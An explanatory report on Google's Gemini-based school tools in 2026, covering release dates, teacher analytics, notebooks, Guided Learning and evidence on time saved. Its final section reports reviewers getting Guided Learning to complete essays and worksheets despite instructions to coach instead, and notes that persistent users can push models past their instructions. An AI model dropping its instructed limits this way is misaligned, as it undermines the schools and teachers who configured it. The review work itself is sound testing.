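# Google's Gemini-based AI tools for schools, October 2026

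## What did Google launch for schools in 2026, and when?

In 2026 Google added a group of AI tools to its school software. The tools run on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and many of them use a class's materials and, for teachers, its grades. A teacher can ask which students are struggling with a unit, and a student can turn the unit's readings into a practice quiz. Google announced the main tools together on 25 June and released them in stages between June and November. A trade magazine reported them as a new wave on 1 October, between two of the releases.

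### The products

Google Workspace for Education is the package of accounts and software that Google's other school tools depend on. A school that signs up gets Google accounts for its staff and students, which include email, file storage, documents, spreadsheets and video calls. The basic edition, Education Fundamentals, is free. Education Standard and Education Plus are paid editions, and schools can also buy extras, chiefly the Teaching and Learning add-on and an AI subscription called Google AI Pro for Education. When Google marks a tool as available in "all editions", that includes the free one.

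Teachers use Google Classroom, part of the package, to post materials and to set, collect and grade assignments. Many schools pair it with Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's ChromeOS and that schools can manage centrally. Google's *Launch Guide* (2026), the catalogue that accompanied the June announcement, lists ten new Chromebook models from six manufacturers. Some paying schools also have Class tools, which let a teacher lock the Chromebooks in a lesson to a single program.

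"Gemini" is the name of both Google's AI models and its general chatbot, the Gemini app, which schools can open to staff and students. Two Gemini products have confusingly similar names. Gemini in Classroom is a set of AI features that users reach through a Gemini tab in Google Classroom. The Classroom app in Gemini connects a teacher's Gemini chatbot to Classroom, so that the chatbot can use the assignments, grades and materials from that teacher's classes. Google calls this information "class context".

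Gemini Notebook is a separate tool, which Google called NotebookLM until July 2026. A user gives it sources, such as PDFs, websites or YouTube videos, then asks questions about them or generates audio summaries, slides and infographics. Burns (2026), in *Gemini Notebook for Teachers*, told teachers that their existing notebooks were still there and that the new name had brought no big overhaul. The change gave Google another set of near-identical names, because the Gemini app has a separate feature called a "study notebook", which tests a student and then builds a plan of short lessons.

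Administrators, the staff who run a school's or district's Google accounts, control who can use these tools by switching services on or off for groups of users. Google (2026) explained the rules for the Gemini tab in Classroom in a 4 August post on Workspace Updates, its blog about releases for customers. The tab is on by default for teachers and for students of all ages, but a student can use it only if the school has also switched on the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook for that student's group. If a school had already turned the tab off for students, it stays off for all of them. A school that wants to exclude only under-18s has to put them in a separate group and turn the tab off there.

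Google gave no total of students and teachers in its June announcements. Kirtikar and Walport (2026), in *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning*, wrote that "millions of people" use Google's AI tools to learn, in and out of the classroom, a figure too vague to measure use in schools. In the companion post for teachers, *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead*, Mennuti (2026) wrote that Google hopes to make AI training available to all 6 million educators in the United States, but this figure does not show how many people use its products.

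### Earlier steps, 2024 to spring 2026

Google first sold Gemini to schools as two paid add-ons. In 2024 it announced that it was extending the chatbot to teenage students. It took a larger step on 30 June 2025, when *New Gemini tools for students and educators* (Kirtikar, 2025) introduced Gemini for Education, a version of the chatbot included free in every Workspace for Education plan. On the same day Google made Gemini in Classroom free in all editions, with more than 30 new functions for teachers, and opened the Gemini app to students of all ages. It also promised that teachers would soon be able to assign students notebooks built from class materials, as well as "Gems", customised versions of the chatbot. Much of what Google presented in 2026 extends those plans.

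*Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) dates Guided Learning to August 2025. In this mode, Gemini coaches a student with questions and steps instead of giving the answer. Until that autumn, only teachers could use the Gemini tab in Classroom. On 19 November 2025, Google opened it to higher education students aged 18 or over, who could use it for explanations of a topic, practice quizzes, flashcards and study guides (Google, 2025).

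In January 2026, Google previewed much of what it planned for the year at BETT, a British trade conference for educational technology. Google (2026) said there that the Classroom app in Gemini would arrive "in the coming weeks". It also invited schools to join pilots of a redesigned Classroom homepage and of student insights, its term for reports to the teacher on how a class or a student is doing with the material. Some features were available immediately, including full-length practice papers for the SAT, an American college admissions test. By 14 April, Google (2026) had made Gemini in Classroom available in every language that Classroom supports.

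### From June to November 2026

Google made its main announcement on 25 June, in a set of blog posts it tied to ISTELive, the Orlando conference of the International Society for Technology in Education (now ISTE+ASCD). *ISTE 2026* (2026), Google's short overview of the day's news, mentions that the company was funding ISTE+ASCD, the conference host, to study how AI can help with student assessment.

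Two of the main tools launched on 25 June. One was the Classroom app in Gemini, for adults and in English only. Google's *Make Gemini more helpful and relevant to your teaching goals* (2026) had described it on 18 June, but in the future tense, so 25 June is the better launch date. Either date is about five months after January, when Google had said the app would arrive in the "coming weeks". The other tool was the study notebook, which Google released only on desktop computers and only to personal accounts whose owners were 18 or older. School accounts, including those of under-18s, were to follow "in the coming weeks".

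Google planned to release the rest later. Mennuti promised teacher-led activities "in the coming months". These are AI exercises that a teacher sets up from chosen class materials and assigns to students. Google planned three kinds, using Guided Learning, study notebooks and Gemini Notebook. It also planned, on the same timetable, a connection that would let other companies' classroom software use class context. A control for locking Chromebooks to Guided Learning was due in July. The *Launch Guide* lists available and planned tools in the same tables, distinguished only by the wording of the last column ("Available globally" or "Will be available globally"), so a hurried reader could easily think they had all launched.

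Google also released smaller updates around the conference. On 24 June, Google (2026) added the Gemini tab to Classroom's Android and iOS apps for teachers and higher-education students, and gave teachers new ready-made prompts for visual aids. On 27 July, as it had told customers it would, Google began rolling out to everyone the redesigned homepage that schools had piloted since the winter. The homepage shows different dashboards to teachers, students and administrators.

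Google opened Gemini in Classroom to students of all ages (K-12, roughly ages 5 to 18) on the web from 10 August and on mobile devices from 17 August. A student can now pick a class and an assignment, and the tool adds the assignment's title, instructions and materials to the prompt. The redesigned homepage also gained a "Learn with Gemini" option beside work that is due soon, for students whose schools have switched on both Gemini in Classroom and the Gemini app.

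Google permits "all ages", but schools may allow fewer. Outwood, a British school trust, lists software changes for its staff in a public log, *Digital updates* (2026). In the 8 September entry, the trust reported that students in years 10 to 13, roughly ages 14 to 18, now had the Gemini tab in their classes. The entry did not mention younger students. By then, Outwood's teachers could also have Gemini draft a rubric, the grid of criteria for marking a piece of work, while setting an assignment.

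Two releases followed in September, both inside the Gemini app. The first was notebooks in Gemini, which brings the contents of Gemini Notebook, a separate tool, into the chatbot. The feature had been available to ordinary Google users since April, and Mehta (2026), in *Notebooks in Gemini arrive for Google Workspace and Education accounts*, reported its extension to schools and businesses on 18 September. It is on by default but works only where the organisation has enabled both Gemini and Gemini Notebook.

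The second September release matters more for October. McNeal (2026) reported on 22 September, in *Google removes the age barrier for Gemini study notebooks*, that Google had begun to give study notebooks to users of all ages with school or work accounts, again provided an administrator had enabled both services. This came almost 13 weeks after the June promise of a release in the "coming weeks". Google warned that the feature could take up to 15 days to appear. Neither September release covered the European Economic Area (the European Union with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), although Google said that study notebooks would reach it within weeks.

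Guided Learning came to Classroom on 3 November, more than four months after the June announcement. The release is worldwide, but Rojas notes that it begins with schools that have already enabled Gemini. Teachers can assign the activity and see how students progress, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out Guided Learning globally in Classroom* (2026). Google announced the release in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), which also said that Guided Learning would come to Google Search. The Search version was a pilot, due later in November in selected American schools. Google also said it would switch its AI products off for K-12 students until a school turns them on, a change it expects to make in early 2027.

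### What "the October launch" can mean

On 1 October 2026, Adam Stone reported in EdTech Magazine's *Google Launches New AI Tools Purpose-Built for Education* that Google "has rolled out a wave of new artificial intelligence features" for education, centred on Google Classroom. His first example is the use of Classroom information inside Gemini through the Classroom app, which teachers had by then been able to use for more than three months.

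CDW, an American company that resells technology to schools and other institutions, publishes the magazine. Its logo is at the top of the article, and the word "Google" in the first sentence links to CDW's sales page for Google products. The publisher therefore earns money when schools buy what the article describes. Google's own posts document the features, but the article is a poor guide to when they began.

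The study notebook is the only main tool whose release overlaps with 1 October. Its 15-day release period ran from 22 September to 7 October, so some students will have first seen study notebooks in their school accounts in the week of the article. Schools in the European Economic Area had to wait longer and may also have received them in October. Some of the other tools had launched three months earlier, while the option for teachers to assign Guided Learning in Classroom was still a month away. "The October launch" is therefore accurate as the date of the magazine's round-up and roughly accurate for study notebooks in schools, but not for the tools as a group.

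### Who can use what

The table lists the main tools. The editions and most of the age and language limits come from the *Launch Guide*, and the later release dates come from the Google posts and press reports above.

| Tool | Announced | Available to schools | Who may use it | Edition | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Classroom, for teachers | Free in all editions from 30 June 2025 | 30 June 2025; mobile apps June 2026 | Teachers | All | All Classroom languages in which Gemini is also available |
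| Gemini in Classroom, for students | 19 November 2025 (higher education, 18+); 25 June 2026 (all ages) | All ages from 10 August 2026; mobile from 17 August | Students of all ages | All | All Classroom languages in which Gemini is also available |
| Classroom app in Gemini | January 2026 | 25 June 2026 | Teachers, 18+ | All | English |
| Study notebooks | 25 June 2026 | From 22 September 2026, except in the European Economic Area | All ages | All | No limit listed |
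| Guided Learning as a teacher-led activity | 25 June 2026 | From 3 November 2026 | Teachers assign it to students | All | All Gemini languages |
| Study notebooks as a teacher-led activity | 25 June 2026 | Promised in June for "the coming months" | Teachers assign them to students | All | All Gemini languages |
| Student insights for Gemini Notebook activities | January 2026 (pilot) | Promised in June for "the coming months" | Teachers | All | All Gemini Notebook languages |
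| Locking Chromebooks to Guided Learning | 25 June 2026 | Planned for July 2026 | Teachers, for students in their lesson | Education Plus or Teaching and Learning add-on | No limit listed |
| Rubrics drafted while setting an assignment | Listed 25 June 2026 | By 25 June 2026 | Teachers | Education Plus or Teaching and Learning add-on | English |

Most of the tools that work from class materials cost schools nothing extra. John Mansel-Pleydell, writing for NWOCA, a technology service for schools in Ohio, similarly classed the Classroom app, the test preparation and the study notebooks as free, and the Chromebook controls as premium. This split is a little awkward for a company that speaks of keeping teachers in the lead, because a school on the free edition can give every student Guided Learning, but its teachers cannot hold a class to that mode during a lesson. To do so, the school needs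 a paid edition or the add-on, and the teacher and every student in the room need a Chromebook.

The other paid features are mostly conveniences for adults. Google AI Pro for Education adds Gemini to everyday office programs, where it can draft documents, build spreadsheets or summarise email, and Google restricts nearly all of these features to users aged 18 or over. The Classroom app, the only tool in the table that lets the general chatbot read a whole class's grades, is also limited to adults.

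Schools that use Canvas, PowerSchool Schoology or Moodle instead of Google Classroom get a reduced version through a connector called Gemini LTI. As of June, teachers using Schoology could select class materials for a Gemini Notebook activity, and Canvas was due to add this soon. Teachers using Moodle had to upload the materials by hand. Student insights were due on Schoology and Canvas in the following months, but only for Gemini Notebook.

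Gemini also reaches classrooms through other organisations' products, most clearly those of Khan Academy, an American nonprofit known for free online lessons. At BETT in January, Google announced a partnership to run Khan Academy's Writing Coach on Gemini models. On 27 August, in *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms*, Carter (2026) added two more Gemini-based products from the partnership for the new school year: interactive visual aids and practice materials that the teacher controls.

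## How do the tools help teachers prepare lessons and follow students' progress?

For teachers, Google's AI mainly drafts lesson plans, quizzes, rubrics and comments on students' work, and helps find students who are falling behind. The Classroom app in Gemini does both in one chat. Its answers need the most checking because they depend on what a class's records contain.

### Asking Gemini about a class

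Most teachers have little to set up because Google switched the Classroom app on by default for schools, though administrators can turn it off for chosen groups. A teacher signs in to Gemini with a school account, types "@Classroom" and clicks the app's name. Gemini may also use Classroom without the tag when a question seems to require it, so teachers who do not want this have to turn the connection off in Gemini's settings. Students aged 18 or over can also connect the app, for example to list their deadlines or make a study plan.

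The Gemini app uses assignments, grades and materials from current and archived classes. Google's guide for teachers gives dozens of sample prompts, many of them for routine tasks. A teacher can ask who didn't hand in yesterday's story, what share of work arrives late, or which assignments still need grading, from oldest to newest. Gemini can also estimate how long a unit took last year from the old assignments' due dates or scheduled dates, if they have them.

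Gemini reads only the grades in Classroom's own gradebook, so it misses any stored in add-ons, which are programs from other companies that run inside Classroom. If a maths department sets its weekly practice in an add-on, Gemini's description of the class's progress will leave out those grades.

Teachers can ask Gemini for lesson materials that fit their class. Google's sample prompts include rewriting an assigned reading at a 5th-grade level while keeping the historical facts, and breaking an essay task into five numbered steps for a student who struggles with complex directions. Another sample prompt is for a worksheet that defines the lesson's five hardest words, for a student with no internet access. A teacher can also ask Gemini to divide a class into three project groups based on the last maths test.

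Gemini returns most of this as text in the chat. It can also save announcements and assignments in Classroom as drafts, in several classes at once, but only the teacher can publish them. It cannot enter grades, send private feedback, or delete or archive anything. According to Google's launch post, it also cannot create rubrics, although the teacher guide offers a prompt for drafting one. Most likely, Gemini can write the criteria as text but cannot build the clickable rubric that Classroom uses for grading.

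Google tells teachers to check the results for accuracy, and much of its guide is about how to word questions. "What do my students need help with in science?" is too vague because it doesn't specify which class the teacher means or how far back to look. Google recommends naming the class, limiting the search to the last three assignments, and requesting the two concepts students missed and an activity to review them. Gemini also lacks information about any particular state's exam, so the teacher has to paste in the list of required topics.

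The main difficulty, even when a teacher asks a precise question, is that a grade doesn't show which concepts a student missed. A gradebook can show that a student got 10 out of 20 on a quiz called "Cell Structure", but Gemini has to infer the missed concept from the quiz's title and materials or from the student's own work. Google is not very clear about how much of that work the app reads. It lists "assignments, grades, and materials" as the context, but its sample prompts include a request for activities based on students' submissions and a question about whether anyone turned in a blank spreadsheet. A teacher who gets back "the top two concepts students missed" should therefore look at a few students' answers before reteaching either of them.

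### Drafting materials inside Classroom

The Gemini tab in Classroom needs less information about the class. According to *Gemini in Classroom*, Google's June 2025 announcement, the teacher enters a grade level and a topic, gets a first draft of a lesson plan, and refines it in conversation. Gemini suggests videos to go with the plan and can turn it into a quiz, which the teacher can export to Google Forms. Google's help page for the tab lists many other starting points, including vocabulary lists, simpler versions of a text, common misconceptions about a topic, audio lessons, and translation into more than 100 languages.

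When the draft is ready, the teacher can click "Add to class" to create an assignment in the chosen class with the file attached. According to Google's 2025 feature notes, the teacher reviews and edits the material before this step. In June 2026 Google promised that teachers would be able to select class materials within the tab, so that a draft could start from readings the class already uses.

Some items in the tab are prewritten prompts that open in the Gemini app. The ones Google added in June 2026 are for making infographics, comic strips or pictures of a concept, using Google's image model, Nano Banana 2. Others are for creating a presentation or an interactive activity, or converting a file into Google Slides. These use a Gemini workspace called Canvas, which is unrelated to the classroom software of the same name.

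Teachers can have Gemini draft a rubric or convert one they already have. Since 5 August, according to Google (2026), a teacher writing an assignment can have Gemini draft a rubric from it and edit the criteria before adding them. The June *Launch Guide* had listed this tool as already available and only in paid editions, but the August post presents it as new and includes the free edition. Google (2026) extended conversion to image files in June, so teachers can use a photograph of a paper rubric. Conversion is less risky than drafting because the teacher has already decided what good work looks like and only has to check that Gemini copied the rubric correctly.

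Gemini can also read a student's written assignment and draft feedback for the teacher. Google announced this feature on 19 February 2026 in *Educators can now get help drafting personalized guidance on written assignments* and completed the release on 30 March, for paying schools only. The teacher opens the private comments on a student's assignment and clicks "Help me write". According to Windows Report's *Google Classroom Introduces Gemini-Powered AI Feedback for Teachers*, the teacher then sets a grade level and may choose a focus, such as grammar, structure or the strength of the argument. Gemini drafts a comment on strengths and weaknesses but does not assign a grade.

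Teachers can edit the draft comment before the student sees it, and Google says this keeps them in control. How much control they keep depends on whether they also read the essay, because the comment might praise a paragraph that misses the point. A teacher with 120 essays to return may read only the comment before sending it under their own name, and Google mentions no check that would prevent this.

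### Flags, learning goals and follow-up work

Classroom analytics, which Google sells with its paid editions, shows teachers short alerts without their having to ask a question. The alerts appear in a separate tab on each class page, above charts of grades, completed assignments and activity. Google (2025) gave the examples of two students who had not visited the class page in the last week, three whose grades had risen by more than 25% since last month, and one who had handed in over half of the month's assignments late. A score below 70% can also trigger an alert. Teachers can also see how many students have not opened the files attached to an assignment, and send those students a reminder, from the page that lists the class's assignments.

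The redesigned homepage that Google (2026) began releasing in July gives teachers a similar view as soon as they open Classroom. Outwood, a British school trust, told its staff that the page shows class insights next to a list of work from the past week that needs marking.

These alerts are mostly counts and percentages, so they are easier to check than a chatbot's summary. They can still mislead a teacher who does not know what goes into them. In *Learn about Classroom analytics as a teacher*, Google explains that a student is "active" if he or she did anything in the class online during the period, even just viewing a page. A student who reads the textbook and works on paper can therefore look less engaged than one who opens a page and closes it again. The completion figure leaves out assignments that nobody submitted online. The figures also exclude anything in the student information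 system, where schools usually keep attendance and official grades. Updates can take 24 hours to appear.

Since May 2026 teachers have also been able to follow progress by topic. Google's *Keep track of student progress with learning standards and skills* (2026) introduced tags that link a piece of work to official standards, such as those of an American state, or to Google's own list of skills, such as "Solve two-step equations". Students and their guardians can see the tags on an assignment. According to Google's *Use Learning Goals in Classroom*, the teacher chooses up to five sets of standards for a class, then attaches up to ten goals to each piece of work. An AI model can read the assignment and propose goals, with a warning that its suggestions "may not be accurate".

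Classroom then calculates a score for each student and goal with simple arithmetic:

goal score = points earned ÷ points possible, across all graded work with that tag

In Google's example, a student gets 50 out of 100 on one assignment and 90 out of 100 on the next, so the goal score is 140 ÷ 200, or 70%. The student may well have mastered the topic by the second assignment, but the earlier result keeps the score down. Assignments worth more points count for more. If the second assignment had been a ten-point quiz with the same 90% result, the score would have been 59 ÷ 110, or 54%. Arrows beside the score show whether the latest assignment raised or lowered it.

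The formula also has a weakness when one piece of work is tagged with several goals, because Classroom applies the overall grade to every goal unless the teacher uses a rubric. A student who gets 50% on a test of both spelling and punctuation scores 50% for each, even if every mistake was in spelling. With a rubric, the teacher can link each goal to its own criterion, and Classroom then counts only the points for that criterion. Teachers who want a separate score for each skill therefore have to mark in more detail.

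Google also plans to connect the alerts to Gemini. In June it listed suggestions, described as "coming soon", that would turn a class insight into a check-in email, a catch-up plan or practice questions for schools with Education Plus or the Teaching and Learning add-on. Until they arrive, a teacher can look at the alert and then ask the Classroom app for the email or the worksheet.

### An invented example: nine weak fractions quizzes

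Suppose 28 students in a maths class take a 20-point fractions quiz on paper. The teacher enters their total scores in Classroom, where the assignment already has the quiz and a worksheet attached. Nineteen students average 17 points, and the other nine score below 14 (70%).

A teacher asks Gemini to list the students who scored below 70% on a quiz, say what they need help with, and draft three versions of a follow-up task at different levels. Gemini has the quiz, the worksheet and 28 scores. It correctly lists nine students and reasonably suggests that they need more practice adding fractions with different denominators, because most of the quiz covers that. It then divides the nine into three groups by score and drafts an easy worksheet with diagrams, a standard one, and a harder one with word problems.

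The students' papers and the attendance register, neither of which Gemini has seen, give a different picture:

| Students | Scores out of 20 | Why the score was low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Absent on the day; the teacher entered a zero until the student could take the quiz |
| 1 | 6 | Ill during the week when the class learned to add fractions |
| 4 | 8, 9, 11, 12 | Added the tops and the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 became 2/5 |
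| 3 | 10, 12, 13 | Added correctly but did not simplify the answers |

Grouping by score puts the absent student with the weakest students, even though the absent student may understand fractions well. It also splits the four students who share a mistake across all three groups, so the one with 12 points gets harder word problems while still adding fractions the wrong way. A check-in email based on the zero could lead a family to think their child is struggling when the child has only been away. The zero also lowers the class average from 75% to 72%.

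Tagging the quiz with "add fractions" and "simplify fractions" would not have helped much without a rubric, because the student with 10 points would have scored 50% on both goals despite adding every fraction correctly.

The teacher can repair the plan in a few minutes by telling Gemini what the papers show. In a second request, the teacher asks for a task with fraction strips for the four students who added the numerators together and the denominators together, practice in simplifying for the three who need it, and a short introduction with worked examples for the student who missed the lessons. That student takes the quiz first. Gemini can draft all three versions quickly, which saves time for a teacher who would otherwise write them in the evening. But to group the students usefully, the teacher still had to read eight papers and remember who was away.

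### Do the tools save teachers time?

In Northern Ireland, 100 teachers used Gemini and other Workspace tools for six months in a pilot with C2k, the programme that runs technology for the region's schools. Participating teachers reported saving an average of 10 hours per week, according to Google's *How AI is giving Northern Ireland teachers time back*.

The 10-hour figure is the teachers' own estimate. Google's account mentions no comparison group and does not explain how teachers made their estimates, or whether they subtracted the time spent checking what Gemini wrote. Google also both supplied the technology and published the result. The more than 600 uses collected in the pilot include letters to parents and risk assessments for class outings, so the 10 hours cannot all count as lesson planning. The pilot came before the Classroom app, so it cannot show whether access to a class's grades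 and materials saves more time.

In a Scottish pilot, staff in two council areas, Argyll and Bute and Clackmannanshire, used Gemini for six months, and 30 volunteers met monthly to discuss it. One aim was to find out how staff could create content with less time and effort. The online introduction to Education Scotland's *Google Gemini Pilot Report, February 2025* (2025) describes positive feedback and "excellent examples of use", but gives no figure for the time saved.

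Schools can also run their own trial with Google's *Gemini Pilot*, a kit that suggests asking how much time educators save per week and surveying them before, during and after the trial. These surveys cost little and can show whether staff like a tool. They are weaker evidence of time saved because a teacher's workload changes over the year. A survey in the exam season and another after it would show a difference with or without Gemini. To separate Gemini's effect from these seasonal changes, a school would need a similar group of teachers working without the tool.

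The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, tested ChatGPT rather than Gemini with science teachers planning lessons for years 7 and 8, roughly ages 11 to 13. One group used ChatGPT with a guide, and the other agreed to avoid generative AI. School Vacancies' *ChatGPT could cut lesson planning time by over 30 per cent* reports that the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week planning for those classes and the other group spent 81.5 minutes. The difference is 25.3 minutes, or 31%.

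An independent panel of teachers also reviewed a sample of the trial's lesson materials for quality, which the Northern Ireland figure does not measure, and found no noticeable difference between the groups. According to a Schools Week article about the trial, one of the findings rested on a limited sample and further work is needed.

The English trial's 25 minutes and the Northern Irish teachers' 10 hours measure different things. The trial covered planning for one subject in two year groups, and its teachers used ChatGPT for only about a third of those lessons, most often to plan a single activity. The Northern Irish teachers estimated savings across their whole job. The English result is still the better guide to what a school should expect from AI in lesson planning, because the trial had a comparison group. It found a worthwhile saving on a specific task, with materials of about the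 same quality. Multiplying that saving across a teacher's timetable would be a mistake, since a science lesson for 12-year-olds may be easier to draft than, say, a literature course for 17-year-olds.

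## How do students use the tools, and what do their teachers see?

A teacher-led activity appears in Google Classroom like any other assignment. Students ask the AI tool questions or take its quizzes, and the teacher gets an AI-written summary for the class and for each student. Teachers can already assign these activities with Gemini Notebook and Guided Learning, and can usually read the conversations too. Google has promised a similar activity for study notebooks. The reports show students' own words, which a gradebook does not, but they leave out much of what students do with the tools.

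### Gemini Notebook

A teacher creates a class notebook from the Classwork page in Google Classroom. According to Google's help page for teachers, Classroom lists files and links the teacher has already posted and copies the ones the teacher selects into the notebook as sources. A notebook can hold up to 50 sources. The teacher can then use them to generate study aids, such as a study guide, a list of common questions or a podcast-style audio summary, and post the notebook to the class.

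For a unit on the French Revolution, a teacher might select a textbook chapter, two speeches and the lesson slides as sources. A student can listen to the audio summary and then ask the notebook why bread prices mattered. Students can read the sources but cannot add to or change them. They also cannot generate study aids in an assigned notebook, so if the teacher made no flashcards, students who want them have to make them elsewhere.

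Teachers can use one notebook with several classes, but any edit then applies to all of them. To remove students' access, the teacher has to change the notebook's sharing settings, because deleting the Classroom post leaves the notebook shared.

The teacher opens the report by clicking an "Insights" button beside the assignment. The top of the report shows how many students opened the notebook and how many started a conversation. Below that, Gemini summarises how the class used the notebook and picks out themes, such as common questions or topics where students may need help. The teacher can click a theme to see sample questions, or a student's name to see that student's summary and full chat transcript. Transcripts are available only when "Gemini activity", a setting for saving chats, is on.

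A transcript can show a teacher mistakes that a grade doesn't. If a student who added fractions wrongly in the invented quiz had typed 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 into a notebook, the teacher could have found the mistake there without going back to the quiz papers.

Google's help page also lists what the reports leave out:

| What the student does | What the teacher sees |
|---|---|
| Types questions into an assigned notebook | A summary, themes and the transcript |
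| Listens to the audio, or uses the quizzes and flashcards | The date of last use, but nothing in the summary |
| Deletes a chat | The chat disappears from the transcripts |
| Chats so much that the conversations exceed Google's usage limits | The transcripts, but no summary |
| Makes a notebook of their own | Nothing, unless the student shares it |
| Chatted before 19 October 2026 | Nothing in the insights |

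The second row is probably the most likely to mislead a teacher. A student could spend an hour on the flashcards, learn them all and still have an empty summary. Another student who asked 20 questions out of curiosity would have a long summary, perhaps with several "areas to support". The teacher might easily conclude that the second student worked harder and was more confused.

Google warns that the insights can contain mistakes and are "not intended for assessment or placement". It tells teachers to check them against students' work and the transcripts. Few teachers will have time to read 28 transcripts after every assignment. It is more realistic to look at the class themes, choose the one that would change the next lesson, and read a few of the conversations it is based on.

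### Study notebooks

A study notebook gives the student a plan to follow. The student types in a goal, such as passing next week's algebra test, or uploads class materials, and then takes a diagnostic quiz. Kirtikar and Walport explain that Gemini uses the results to build a series of short interactive lessons. Gemini revises the lessons after later quizzes and when the student uploads new material.

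The progress page divides the goal into more than 100 objectives, according to eWeek's *Gemini Study Notebooks Are Coming to Google Classroom* (2026). It sorts them into "Strengths", "Focus areas" and "Not started". If a student answered the diagnostic questions on slope correctly but got those on simultaneous equations wrong, slope would go under "Strengths", and the lessons would focus on simultaneous equations until a later quiz showed improvement. The student can also ask questions inside a lesson.

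Unless the first quiz is very long, it can test only some of those 100 objectives, and a lucky guess could make a weak topic look strong. A student who skips the later quizzes therefore keeps a plan based on very few answers.

Study notebooks can also prepare students for the SAT. In June, Google announced full-length practice tests for two other American admissions exams, the ACT for college and the GRE for graduate school. It made the practice tests with The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company. Students who finish one see their results by topic. Study notebooks sync with Gemini Notebook, where students can turn their materials into flashcards or infographics.

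Google's *Launch Guide* described a version for teachers to assign. Students would start with the same kind of diagnostic quiz, but their lessons would then differ, so two students with the same assignment might study different topics.

Kirtikar and Walport wrote that teachers would see where the class or an individual student might need extra help, but they gave no details of the report that would show this. If the report uses quiz answers, it could be better evidence than a summary of chats, because quiet students have to answer the questions too.

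### What students can do without an assignment

Students can work on their own with the quizzes, flashcards and study guides in Classroom's Gemini tab. According to Google's list of the tools, the quizzes come with hints and feedback. Explanations of a topic use Guided Learning, and the tab also has a tool for creating images.

Students can also make their own notebooks from a class's materials. Google (2026) introduced these personal class notebooks in April and suggested using them to prepare for exams or catch up on missed lessons. Like the notebooks teachers assign, they can hold up to 50 sources, but the student controls them and can generate flashcards, audio or video summaries, and interactive diagrams without asking the teacher.

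Teachers cannot see these notebooks unless the student shares them. This may help a 16-year-old who still finds long division hard and would rather not have a teacher read their questions. It also means a teacher may not notice when a student comes to depend on the tool for all their homework.

### Guided Learning

In *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, Meares (2025) explains that Google's team created the coaching in Guided Learning with system instructions, which are standing directions that a model receives along with the user's message. The instructions tell Gemini to ask what the student means if a request is unclear, and to guide the student to a homework answer. Gemini can set out a study plan, check the student's understanding after each step and finish with a recap. It can also add diagrams and YouTube videos.

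Students do not need to know the subject before they start. Gemini first explains some of the basics and then asks the student questions, according to Control Alt Achieve's *Gemini's Guided Learning* (2025). *Guided Learning in Gemini*, Google's launch post for the mode, describes many of these questions as open-ended.

*Guided Learning and Support in Google Classroom* (Brayall, 2026) is a walkthrough of the version for teachers, written for colleagues at Londonderry High School. Brayall tried it with a study guide for the US citizenship exam, which the school's civics classes had just taken. To set up an activity, the teacher creates an assignment if everyone has to do it for a grade, or a "material" if it is optional help. The teacher then clicks "Guided learning" and attaches up to five documents, which can be new uploads or files already in Classroom. Before posting the activity, the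 teacher can try it as a student would.

A student who opens the activity first sees a notice that the teacher can read the responses. After that, Brayall writes, the activity is "essentially an open space for them to ask questions". A student who does not know what to ask may therefore not get far. The teacher could help by adding instructions to the assignment, for example to start with two questions they got wrong on the last quiz.

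Afterwards the teacher can read the full transcript and AI-written summaries for each student and the whole class. Brayall found these especially useful for seeing what confused students most. The walkthrough supports the main points of Google's June description: teachers choose the materials, the tool guides students with questions, and teachers get reports on individuals and the class.

Teachers have less control than Google's phrase "educators in the lead" suggests. Brayall was disappointed that they cannot tell the tutor how to behave, for example to give the answer after a certain number of wrong attempts. A teacher may want patient questioning in a first lesson on equations and quick worked answers the night before a test, but Guided Learning has no setting to choose between them.

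Teachers can also assign Gems, which are custom versions of Gemini. They can write a Gem's instructions, but Google's help page mentions only that they can check who opened it and who started a conversation. Guided Learning lets teachers read the transcripts but not direct the tutor, so neither tool does both. Google plans to withdraw Gems from school accounts on or after 1 June 2027 and turn existing ones into "skills" in the Gemini app.

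### An invented exchange about a linear equation

This exchange is fictional but follows the behaviour Google describes. A student types a homework equation, 4(x − 3) = 2x + 6, into Guided Learning and asks, "What's x?"

Gemini explains that the goal is to get x alone on one side, and that the first step is to remove the brackets. It asks the student to multiply out 4(x − 3). The student multiplies only the first term and replies "4x − 3".

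Gemini suggests testing this by working out 4(x − 3) and 4x − 3 when x is 5. The student gets 8 for the first and 17 for the second, sees that they should have matched, and corrects the expression to 4x − 12.

The equation is now 4x − 12 = 2x + 6. Gemini's next question is how to bring the x terms together. The student subtracts 2x from both sides, adds 12 to both sides and gets 2x = 18, so x = 9. Gemini then prompts the student to check the answer in the original equation, where both sides come to 24. Finally, Gemini summarizes the mistake with the brackets and provides a similar equation for practice.

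An ordinary chatbot could have given x = 9, with all the working, in a few seconds. The coached version might take five minutes, and a student with 20 equations due in the morning may lose patience after the first. But the teacher would learn more from the transcript than from a correct answer on a worksheet, because it would show the mistake and how the student fixed it.

### Can students get the answer elsewhere?

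Outside a supervised lesson, very little stops students from getting the answer elsewhere, and the nearest alternative has been ordinary Gemini. Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group that reviews technology for children, tested the schools' version of Gemini in January. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reported that students could switch from Guided Learning to ordinary Gemini at any time. The reviewers also got Guided Learning itself to complete essays, problem sets and uploaded worksheets.

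The reviewers tested the mode in the Gemini app about ten months before Google released the Classroom version. Brayall tested the Classroom version and wrote that it will not give answers. But a teacher previewing a study guide pushes the tool for answers much less than a teenager who wants to finish quickly. Google also built the coaching by giving the model instructions, and a persistent user can sometimes get a model to stop following its instructions.

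Guided Learning can still be a good tutor for a student who wants one. Tech & Learning's *Gemini’s Guided Learning Mode From Google AI*, a review updated in July 2026, rated it among the best AI tutors its writer had found. Common Sense Media also thought it could help students understand concepts more deeply, but only if they chose to use it and took part properly.

Google now plans to choose Gemini's mode for students on school accounts. Meltzer (2026), in *Google promises to stop doing students’ homework for them*, reported for the education news site Chalkbeat that Gemini will run in Guided Learning mode when schools turn it on for students. This would remove the easiest way to get a finished answer, provided that students cannot switch the mode off and that it does not do the work for them.

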